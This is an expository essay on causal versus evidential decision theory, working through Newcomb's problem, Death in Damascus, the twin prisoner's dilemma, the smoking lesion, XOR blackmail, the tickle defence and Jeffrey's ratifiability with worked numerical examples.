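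Dorst's argument depends on which worlds count as near. If the agent acts differently in a world with the same past, the forecast in that world is wrong. Causal decision theorists regard such a world as nearer than one where the past also differs and the forecast is correct, however rarely the predictor makes mistakes. Dorst assumes that every nearby world contains a correct forecast, which rules out their view from the start. He is right that an agent could hardly trust the predictor while believing that it fails in many nearby worlds. But a predictor can be very reliable across the situations the agent might be in and still be wrong in the one situation we reach by changing the act and nothing before it.

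### Evidence from the agent's own inclination

In his 1981 version of CDT, Lewis weighted each hypothesis about what depends on the act, which he called a dependency hypothesis, by the agent's unconditional credence in it. Price explains that Lewis insisted on this because weights conditional on the act would bring back the options' "news-bearing aspect", which he wanted to suppress, and the formula would then give EDT's values.

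But the unconditional credences also reflect evidence about the prediction, because they depend on how likely the agent is to choose each act. If the agent from the earlier illustration goes from 60% to 90% likely to one-box, the credence that the million is there rises from 0.598 to 0.892. CDT's values for both acts rise by $294,000, so two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

In other problems the ranking itself changes. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, adapt an example from Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a person in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. He decided yesterday whether to look in Damascus or in Aleppo, based on a perfect prediction of where they would be, and he cannot change his plan. They can stay for free or flee to Aleppo for $1, and they value their life at $1,000. If *s* is their credence that they will stay, it is also their credence that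 Death will be in Damascus, so CDT gives these values:

- Staying: 1,000(1 − *s*)
- Fleeing: 1,000*s* − 1

| Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 |

As with the poisoned vials, expecting to do one act makes the other look better. On Joyce's version of CDT, deliberation again continues until the two acts have equal value, here when the person's credence in staying is 0.5005. Soares and Levinstein assume that the person decides by tossing a mental coin with that bias. Death has foreseen how the coin will land, so the person dies either way, sometimes after paying the dollar. EDT values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, so it recommends staying, which saves the dollar.

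CDT therefore lets agents treat their own inclinations as evidence about the prediction. It uses what the agent already believes about the coming choice and excludes only the extra evidence that would come from supposing one act or the other. Causal decision theorists draw the line there because the agent already has the inclination when deciding but has not yet one-boxed. But the person in Damascus also knows, before doing anything, that they will meet Death whether they stay or flee. CDT still assigns each act a nearly even chance of escape at the end of their deliberation.

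This has led some causal decision theorists to revise the theory. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* proposes that agents prefer acts that bring news that the acts themselves would make things better, and ignore news about how good things already are. The revised theory's recommendations do not depend on how likely the agent is to choose each act. In Newcomb's problem, news about yesterday's forecast is news about how good things already are, so it still does not count in favour of one-boxing.

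CDT can also come to recommend an option because the agent is inclined to choose it. In a variant in Cavalcanti's *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), the predictor has put a million dollars in whichever of a million closed boxes she expects Alice to pick. Alice can pick one box or take $1,000 instead. If she thinks the money is equally likely to be in any of the boxes, CDT values each box at $1 and recommends taking the $1,000. The dominance argument doesn't support this recommendation, because picking the right box pays far more than $1,000. The recommendation changes if Alice comes to think there is a 1% chance that she will pick box 3679. The probability that the million is in that box is then also about 1%, so the box is worth about $10,000 to her and CDT recommends picking it.

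### Evidence that overrides known chances

Price approaches the question by comparing causation with chance. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance. Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. Someone with such evidence should follow it, even if they know the coin is fair.

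In Price's first example, God offers a person a choice of bets on a fair coin. A bet on heads pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and a bet on tails pays $50 if it lands tails. Based on the coin's chances, the heads bet is worth $50 and the tails bet $25. Satan then truthfully adds that when this person bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. On this evidence, the heads bet is worth about $1 and the tails bet about $49.50. By Lewis's own policy, the person should bet on tails.

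Price then adds the option of not betting, in which case the coin has an even chance of landing heads. Satan's evidence now applies only if the person bets. Price argues that CDT must use the unconditional chance of a half, and so recommends betting on heads. Both bets are free, so nobody would want to decline them, yet adding that option would have reversed the choice between the two bets. Lewis could avoid the reversal by recommending the same bet in both games, but recommending heads would violate his policy on inadmissible evidence, and recommending tails would violate CDT.

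This problem is less serious if agents can have credences in their own acts. Let *b* be the person's credence that they will bet. Their unconditional credence in heads is then 0.01*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*), and CDT favours tails when this is below a third, which requires *b* to be above about 0.34. Someone offered a free bet will surely be more confident than this that they will take it. But Price, like Levi, holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so he would not allow the agent a credence in betting. His dilemma for Lewis therefore depends on a thesis that many causal decision theorists reject.

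These bets also differ from Newcomb's problem. Satan's evidence makes tails 99% likely whichever side the person bets on, so the choice of side is not itself evidence about the coin. A causal decision theorist can use Satan's evidence for the same reason they can use any other evidence about a coin.

Price's last version removes this difference. An opaque box will contain a million dollars if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The agent can take only this box or also take a second box containing $1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The payoffs and conditional probabilities are now the same as in Newcomb's problem.

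Lewis's theory recommends different acts depending on which dependency hypotheses it uses. If they are "heads" and "tails", with credences *p* and 1 − *p*, it recommends two-boxing as before. But *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that, for cases involving chance, Lewis used hypotheses about what the chances would be given each act. In this game the only such hypothesis is that the coin is fair whatever the agent does. The value of one-boxing under that hypothesis still depends on how likely tails is given one-boxing, which an agent who trusts Satan will put at 99%, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Lewis knew that foreknowledge of chance events raised problems for theories like his, and set such cases aside as ones on which he had "no firm views".

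Joyce's general reply to one-boxers applies to this version. A person who took one box and won the million must admit they would have won it anyway, and so would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price notes that the reply does not apply to the betting game, where someone who won by betting on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads. He therefore thinks a causal decision theorist could follow EDT's recommendation in the betting games and still take both boxes here.

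To answer Joyce, Price questions whether the million would have been there anyway. He proposes that B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would treat A as evidence about B. By this definition the contents of the box depend causally on the choice, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Price allows that people may prefer a narrower concept of causation, but he thinks rational choice should then follow the evidence, as it does when evidence overrides known chances. A similar dispute arises over bets on the past. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends CDT, arguing that foreknowledge creates no new problems for it. Gallow attributes some of the alleged problems to theories of what "if I were to" means, and considers others to be old problems in a new form.

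Price's comparison shows that Lewis gave evidence priority over chance, which is one kind of objective fact. It doesn't show that evidence has priority over causal facts too. We use chances when we don't know how things will turn out, so better information about the outcome can replace them. But someone who knew exactly what was in the box could still need causal facts to know what difference an act would make.

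### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that we already face the same problem with other people, though the predictor can seem too artificial to teach us much about choice. He imagines two prisoners in separate rooms, each offered $1,000. A prisoner who declines the money gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1 million.

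| | The other declines the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You decline | You each get $1,000,000 | You get $0, the other gets $1,001,000 |
| You take it | You get $1,001,000, the other gets $0 | You each get $1,000 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by taking the money, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both take it than if they both decline. Each prisoner's payoffs are also the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

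Lewis arrives at the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing inessential features from Newcomb's problem. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it. Nobody even needs to make a forecast, provided that the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. One good process would be to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person who faces the same choice.

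The replica need not be very good. Lewis shows that EDT and CDT disagree whenever the average of the agent's two conditional credences in a match, one for each act, is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller sum divided by the larger. With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5005. The threshold rises as the two sums get closer. If declining gave the other prisoner only $2,000, it would be 0.75, and a prisoner would need much more reason to think the two were alike.

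Soares and Levinstein describe the clearest case, in which the other prisoner is the agent's psychological twin and has the same information. CDT recommends taking the money because neither choice affects the other. EDT recommends declining it because the twin will very probably do the same. Soares and Levinstein's own theory, functional decision theory, also recommends declining because it treats the two choices as outputs of the same algorithm.

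Lewis would take the $1,000 however similar the prisoners were. Leslie (1991) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same considerations. He imagines a perfect double in another half of the universe, who is sure to throw a stone if he does. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causing" and admits that it is not true causation, but he holds that it is just as good for making sure that things get done. On his view, someone who wants a bird killed in the double's half of the universe can ensure it by throwing a stone himself.

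The threshold is low enough that EDT and CDT still disagree when an agent thinks a match is only 90% likely, and such an agent can take all four outcomes seriously. This answers the objection that if the prisoners are certain to choose alike, the outcomes in which they choose differently are not really possible and the dilemma has only two outcomes left. Lewis's argument does not settle which theory is right, but it does imply that anyone who would take one box because the predictor is reliable should also be willing to decline the money when facing a sufficiently similar partner.

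### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers can also point to the results. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

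Lewis reports that one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there were no millions for them to take, because the predictor had reserved the money for people it expected to be irrational. Gibbard and Harper draw the moral that irrationality will be richly rewarded when a reliable predictor rewards the people it expects to be irrational. Schwarz likewise holds that two-boxing is the rational choice, though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million.

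This reply relies on comparing people within each column of the table. Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers with the same box contents, whether the box was full or empty. The large difference between the two groups' averages comes from how many people in each group had a full box. One-boxers answer that this comparison leaves out what matters, because the group an agent joins is evidence of how likely the agent is to have a full box.

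Lewis asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor could foreseeably reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concludes that they need not, and his argument is a neat one. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million just when it foresees the act that EDT counts as irrational. Let *x* be the probability of the million given one-boxing, and *y* its probability given two-boxing. There are three possibilities:

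- If *x* is less than *y* + 0.001, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor will then reward one-boxing, so *x* is close to 1 and *y* is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If *x* equals *y* + 0.001, neither act is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Both probabilities are then close to 0, and Lewis finds a contradiction here too.
- If *x* is greater than *y* + 0.001, EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. The predictor will then reward two-boxing, so *y* is close to 1 and *x* is close to 0, which is again a contradiction.

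The second case needs a slightly stronger assumption than Lewis states, since two probabilities close to 0 could still differ by 0.001. If it is certain that the predictor never leaves a million, both are exactly 0 and the contradiction follows. In general, expecting a large enough reward for an act gives an agent a reason to do it by EDT's standard, but not by CDT's, because the act may not bring about the reward. Each side can therefore consistently keep its view of the results, and Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* defends this verdict, which it also attributes to Horgan.

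Oesterheld and Conitzer give another reason not to judge decision theories simply by who ends up with more. For any theory, someone could design a problem that pays people for using a different one. Newcomb's problem is not quite like that, because the money depends on the predicted act, whatever theory led to it. A two-boxer could have been a one-boxer and received the million. Under CDT, an agent who can still influence what the predictor observes should commit to one-boxing, and pay to do so if necessary. The agent should two-box only once that opportunity has passed.

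In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe debate this question. Chloe ends up defending a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth a person's choices create in the long run, not the wealth the person has. By that measure, two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because they add $1,000 to whatever the predictor left. But anyone who thinks one-boxing is a good way to get $1 million will not accept that measure.

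### Can a seller make money from causal decision theorists?

The results would be more troubling for CDT if its followers gave away money they could have kept, but in Newcomb's problem they leave with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore designed a problem in which a CDT agent pays to play and loses on average.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money:

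0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. Of 1,000 people who buy a box, about 250 will find $3, so together they will pay $1,000 and get back about $750.

CDT uses the buyer's credence that the money is in each box, without supposing that the buyer chooses it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted a purchase of the first or second box, and *p*₀ the credence that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains $3 unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, so the probability that it is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. The probability for the second is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be a half or more. The value of buying that box is then at least:

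0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So CDT recommends buying a box, although the buyer can foresee regretting it. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase is evidence about the prediction, so even under CDT the box is worth only $0.75.

A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers not to bring the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. A CDT agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It would have lost nothing if it had turned down both offers.

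The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens a reply causal decision theorists might give, that nobody could predict them well enough. If she is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, she can put in the boxes any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*) and still attract a CDT buyer and make a profit. With 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. In a forum thread about *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a commenter suggests an everyday equivalent, in which someone with a slight edge at rock-paper-scissors offers slightly favourable odds on a game.

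A buyer could profit by tossing an unpredictable coin to choose a box, since each box would then have an even chance of containing $3. But CDT doesn't require this, because it never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the better box. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, and CDT would recommend against it.

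Another response is to change how CDT handles decisions over time. A buyer could follow the plan they would have committed to on Monday, and so refuse to pay the $0.20. This doesn't help when the only decision is whether to buy a box. Oddly, it could also make the recommendation in Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent had made some trivial choice, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor observed them.

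In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a CDT agent should use the credences they had before deliberating. On his version of CDT, an act is rational only if it is best by the agent's credences at the time of choosing. Someone about to buy the first box will think that the second probably has the money, so buying the first is not rational, and the same is true of buying the second. Buying nothing is not rational either, because both boxes would then probably be full. The agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent will make a profit on average and do better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

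Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee it. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no further guidance here. On his reply, CDT does not recommend buying a box. But unless he adds a further rule, CDT also gives a predictable agent no recommendation at all, in a case where EDT gives a simple and sensible one.

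Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first problem a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The problem does not refute the dominance argument, because buying nothing is not dominated by buying either box. They describe a version of CDT that refuses both boxes and still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the distribution that is worst for that act. Each box is probably empty on at least one distribution, so the agent buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution.

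## Which correlations should not affect a choice, and can evidential theory discard them?

Even to committed one-boxers, some correlations between acts and states seem to be bad guides to action. EDT's formula does not distinguish these from the correlation with a prediction, because the only credences it uses are conditional on the act. The suspect correlations have at least four sources: coincidence, a common cause that bypasses the agent's deliberation, the agent's near-certainty about what they will do, and selection in what the agent observes. A defender of EDT can either try to show that a rational agent would not have the troublesome conditional credences or accept the advice that follows from them.

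### Coincidence and common causes

Coincidences are the easiest correlations to discard. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A buyer who knows that the match is a coincidence will have the same credence about the Tokyo calculator's colour whichever colour they buy. EDT uses the agent's credences, not past frequencies, so a correlation that the agent recognises as chance does not affect EDT's recommendation.

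A correlation produced by a common cause is harder to dismiss, because it will continue. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports that tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both a desire to smoke and cancer. The companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Under EDT, it seems those people should stop, since smoking would be evidence that they have the disposition.

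In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Skyrms, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. Smoking is harmless. The agent cannot observe the lesion, values smoking at $1,000 and values avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

Gibbard and Harper noticed that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares show it by renaming the variables:

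| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to one-box | No lesion |
| Disposition to two-box | Lesion |
| Prediction of one-boxing | No cancer |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Box full | Agent lives |
| Box empty | Agent dies |
| Taking one box | Refraining |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |

If the act reveals the lesion as reliably as it reveals the disposition in Newcomb's problem, the earlier calculations carry over. EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. CDT values smoking at $1,000 more than refraining, whatever the agent's credence in having the lesion. So EDT recommends one-boxing and refraining, and CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking. Many people would prefer to one-box and smoke, but neither theory allows this unless the two problems differ in some way that the renaming leaves out. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and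 Soares defend, allows it because a predictor models the agent's decision procedure and a lesion does not.

In 1969, Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers that the difference appears once the agent can commit in advance. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the prediction but would have no reason to commit to not smoking, because that would not affect whether it has the lesion. Two-boxers can accept this, since they recommend two-boxing only after the chance to commit has passed.

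Yudkowsky also gives a case in which the act is beneficial. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among those with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among those without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum therefore protects both groups. But suppose nine in ten chewers have the gene and only one in ten non-chewers do. Then about 81% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers die, so an EDT agent relying on these overall rates would give up gum even though it protects them.

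### Near-certainty about one's own act

In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done. An agent who learns that this has happened must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose the agent is certain that they would take the $1 unless a ray struck. Conditional on taking the $100, a ray has struck, and the agent loses $900 after paying the $1,000 hospital bill. Conditional on taking the $1, no ray has struck, and the agent gains $1. EDT therefore recommends taking the $1, which confirms the agent's expectation. The ray is a common cause of the unexpected act and the hospital bill, but the act is strong evidence of a ray only because the agent is so sure that they would not otherwise take the $100.

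The agent has to be very sure indeed. Let *r* be the probability of a ray and *s* the agent's credence that they would take the $100 without one. Then:

Cr(ray | takes $100) = *r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)]

EDT prefers the $1 only if this is above about 0.099, because only then does the higher chance of the $1,000 bill outweigh the extra $99. If *r* is one in a million, *s* must be below about nine in a million. An agent with more doubt than that will take the $100.

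An agent who was this certain of taking the smaller sum could not use EDT to reason their way out of the belief, though a defender of EDT can fairly ask how anyone would become so certain. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Spohn for the general point that sufficiently extreme credences can lead an EDT agent to do anything. A CDT agent would take the $100 whatever they expected to do, because taking it does not attract cosmic rays.

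### Selection of what the agent observes

Yudkowsky and Soares's other main case is XOR blackmail, which they credit to Soares and Benja Fallenstein. "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". (Yudkowsky would not call it blackmail in the ordinary sense, according to the forum page *termite dilemma*.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter just in case exactly one of these is true:

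- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and the predictor is never wrong. Given that the letter has arrived, if the recipient pays, there are no termites and the loss is $1,000. If the recipient refuses, there are termites and the loss is $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

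To see where the correlation comes from, suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Receive the letter | Average loss among those who receive it | Total loss for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 990, none with termites | $1,000 | $10,990,000 |
| Refusers | 10, all with termites | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Termites are equally common among payers and refusers. But payers get the letter only if their houses are free of termites, and refusers get it only if their houses are infested, so paying seems to protect the house if we look only at people who received the letter. Across everyone, being a payer costs an extra $990 on average and doesn't prevent any infestations.

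Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give an example without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is either red or green. It is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, and he is certain he makes the same choice every time.

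John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His credence that he will be tortured is then about 87%, when each occasion on which he might be seeing red is weighted by its probability. Since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, EDT recommends paying, even though paying only makes the light less informative.

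Isaacs and Levinstein think this supports Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They report Ahmed's reply that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend taking a pill that makes people believe all is well, and that EDT does not recommend this. They agree about the pill but still count John's payment as mismanaging the news. They concede that the result depends on a disputed view about how to update beliefs when one does not know what time it is. On a rival view, paying would not change John's credence in torture, and EDT would recommend that he keep his dollar.

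### The tickle defence

The usual evidentialist answer to the smoking lesion is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and agents can notice whether they have that urge. Once they know, they learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking, because the urge screens off the act from the lesion.

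Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion. Of those 500, 450 have the urge to smoke, as do 50 of the other 500. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the urge smoke, and 10% of people without it do.

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and urge | 360 | 90 |
| Lesion, no urge | 5 | 45 |
| No lesion, urge | 40 | 10 |
| No lesion, no urge | 45 | 405 |

In the whole population, 365 of the 450 smokers (81%) have the lesion, as do 135 of the 550 people who refrain (25%). Among people with the urge, 360 of the 400 smokers and 90 of the 100 who refrain have the lesion, which is 90% of each group. Among people without the urge, 10% of each group have it.

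With Yudkowsky and Soares's cancer rates and values, EDT gives these results:

| What the agent knows | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the urge | about $196,000 | about $749,000 |
| Has the urge | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| Does not have the urge | $893,000 | $892,000 |

Noticing the urge is terrible news, but the agent gets that news before choosing, and it is equally bad whatever the agent chooses. EDT therefore recommends smoking, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT.

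EDT recommends smoking only if the urge screens off the lesion from the choice almost completely. Suppose that people who have the urge but not the lesion smoke only 40% of the time. Then, among people with the urge, the lesion has a probability of about 95% given smoking and 75% given refraining. EDT would again recommend refraining, because this gap is about 20 percentage points, and a gap of about a tenth of a point is enough to outweigh the $1,000.

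Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* uses the tickle defence to argue that EDT gives no obviously bad advice in realistic cases. Schwarz discusses the argument in a blog post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic conflicts between EDT and CDT, and in these neither theory's answer is obviously wrong.

One objection, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that the gene might affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees. The same reply would work for the cosmic ray problem if the ray strikes between the decision and the movement. Deciding to take the $100 would then be no evidence of a ray, and EDT would recommend it. The reply fails if the ray changes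 the decision itself.

Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that agents know their own desires. EDT tells agents to choose the act that is best by their beliefs and desires, and someone could do this reliably without being able to report either. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal the desire, because agents who decide to smoke become confident that they will. But Schwarz points out that smoking is still bad news for someone who has not made up their mind, and by the time they are certain they will smoke, they have already decided.

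Ahmed also argues, without assuming full self-knowledge, that if an agent refrains because smoking would be bad news, this shows only that the agent follows EDT and is no evidence about whether the agent has the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking and the lesion could not be correlated there. An EDT agent would have to learn the correlation from people who decide differently and wrongly apply it to its own case. They consider the smoking lesion problem so confused that philosophers should abandon it.

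Schwarz tries to repair the case by supposing that the gene produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. All carriers therefore smoke, which is rational even by EDT's standard. An agent who lacks the gene, but does not know how strong their desire is, can learn from refraining that they are not a carrier, so EDT recommends refraining. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. It requires an agent who cannot tell an overwhelming craving from a mild liking, which makes it a much weaker objection to EDT than the original problem seemed to be.

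### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, added another filter in its 1983 edition. He separated the final decision to do an act from its performance, since something may prevent an agent from carrying out a decision. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, no other act would have a higher expected value than the chosen one. Writing D_A for a final decision to do A, the condition is:

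EV(A | D_A) ≥ EV(B | D_A), for every alternative B

In the smoking lesion, conditioning on the decision removes the correlation without requiring the agent to notice an urge. If the lesion affects smoking only by affecting the decision, then once the decision is given, the act of smoking adds no evidence about the lesion. Smoking would still be worth $1,000 more even given a decision to refrain, so only the decision to smoke is ratifiable.

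Newcomb's problem comes out the same way. If the predictor is 99% accurate about final decisions and the performance adds nothing, the values are:

| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is better in each row, so only the decision to two-box is ratifiable. An agent who makes only ratifiable decisions will smoke, but will also take both boxes.

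The ratifiability test does less well in other cases. In the cosmic ray problem both decisions are ratifiable, so the test does not exclude the foolish option of taking the $1. If the agent has decided to take the $1, taking the $100 would mean a ray and a net loss of $900. If the agent has decided to take the $100, taking the $1 would mean a ray and a net loss of $999. In the Damascus case neither decision is ratifiable, because each makes the other city look safer. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly stop John from paying, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes forbids every option.

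### Does self-knowledge bring back two-boxing?

Eells extended the tickle defence to cases without a noticeable urge. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through their beliefs and desires. He argued that an agent who knows these already has all the evidence that the act could provide. He called this knowledge a metatickle and concluded that an EDT agent would take both boxes. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists then thought two-boxing rational, so the result counted in the defence's favour. Someone who wants EDT to recommend one-boxing needs the defence to discard the correlation with the gene but keep the one with the predictor, and Yudkowsky asks what would justify treating them differently.

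Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) examines whether deliberation leads where Eells says it does. Skyrms had modelled an agent who grows more confident of doing whichever act currently looks better. As the agent approaches certainty about either act, the correlation between act and prediction fades. For illustration, let *q* be the agent's credence in two-boxing, and let the gap between the probabilities of the million given each act be 3.92*q*(1 − *q*). For an undecided agent the gap is 0.98, so the agent moves towards one-boxing. But when the gap has shrunk to 0.001, the two acts are equally good, and deliberation stops with the agent about 99.97% sure of one-boxing. Skyrms described such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In this example, only an agent who began more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing would end up certain of it.

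Huttegger thinks the agent in this model stops deliberating too soon, because two acts can look equally good while the agent still has more to learn about their own attitudes. In his model the agent keeps learning, and the correlation keeps shrinking until two-boxing looks better. Deliberation may move towards one-boxing for a while, but it always ends in two-boxing.

This result holds for agents who choose purely from their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. Huttegger calls this acting with integrity. He allows that an agent may reasonably believe the predictor knows more about how they make decisions than they do. In that case, deliberation may not remove the correlation, and the agent may one-box. Lewis thought the tickle defence succeeded for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but that a decision theory should also advise people who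 lack self-knowledge.

The defence is more convincing for ordinary people in the lesion case than in the predictor case. The lesion affects how much people want to smoke, and they can usually tell how strong that desire is. One-boxers and two-boxers both want the money, so they cannot infer the prediction from noticing that desire.

Schwarz describes a test that someone might nearly be able to run. The subject takes a pill that blocks memory formation for a few minutes, and is told that they faced the same choice yesterday under the same conditions. A transparent box holds $10 for the subject's favourite charity, and an opaque one holds $1,000 if they took one box yesterday and nothing if they took both. The subject can know exactly how much they care about the charity and still be unsure what they chose yesterday. If their choices on successive days usually match, today's choice is evidence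 about yesterday's.

### Do the filters stop XOR blackmail?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither filter helps with XOR blackmail. An EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge pays, and so does one who already knows that they will pay. This is correct for their infallible predictor, because her letter is true whatever the homeowner does. If a homeowner who has decided to pay then refuses, there must be termites.

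But the result changes if the predictor forecasts the decision and cannot foresee a failure to carry it out. Supposing a final decision to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and the homeowner would save $1,000 by refusing. Supposing a final decision to refuse, it means that there are termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to the loss. Refusing is then the only ratifiable decision. The two kinds of forecast make the same difference in Newcomb's problem:

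| What the forecast is always right about | Ratifiable in Newcomb's problem | Ratifiable in XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision only | Two-boxing | Refusing |
| The act actually performed | One-boxing | Paying |

The tickle defence follows the same pattern. If homeowners know everything about themselves that the predictor used, they can work out from the letter whether they have termites, and paying tells them nothing more. If the forecast depends on something they do not know, paying can still be good news. So the complaint that these filters discard the predictor and the complaint that they leave XOR blackmail in place apply to different kinds of predictor. But many one-boxers want to take one box and also refuse to pay, and neither filter lets an agent do both.

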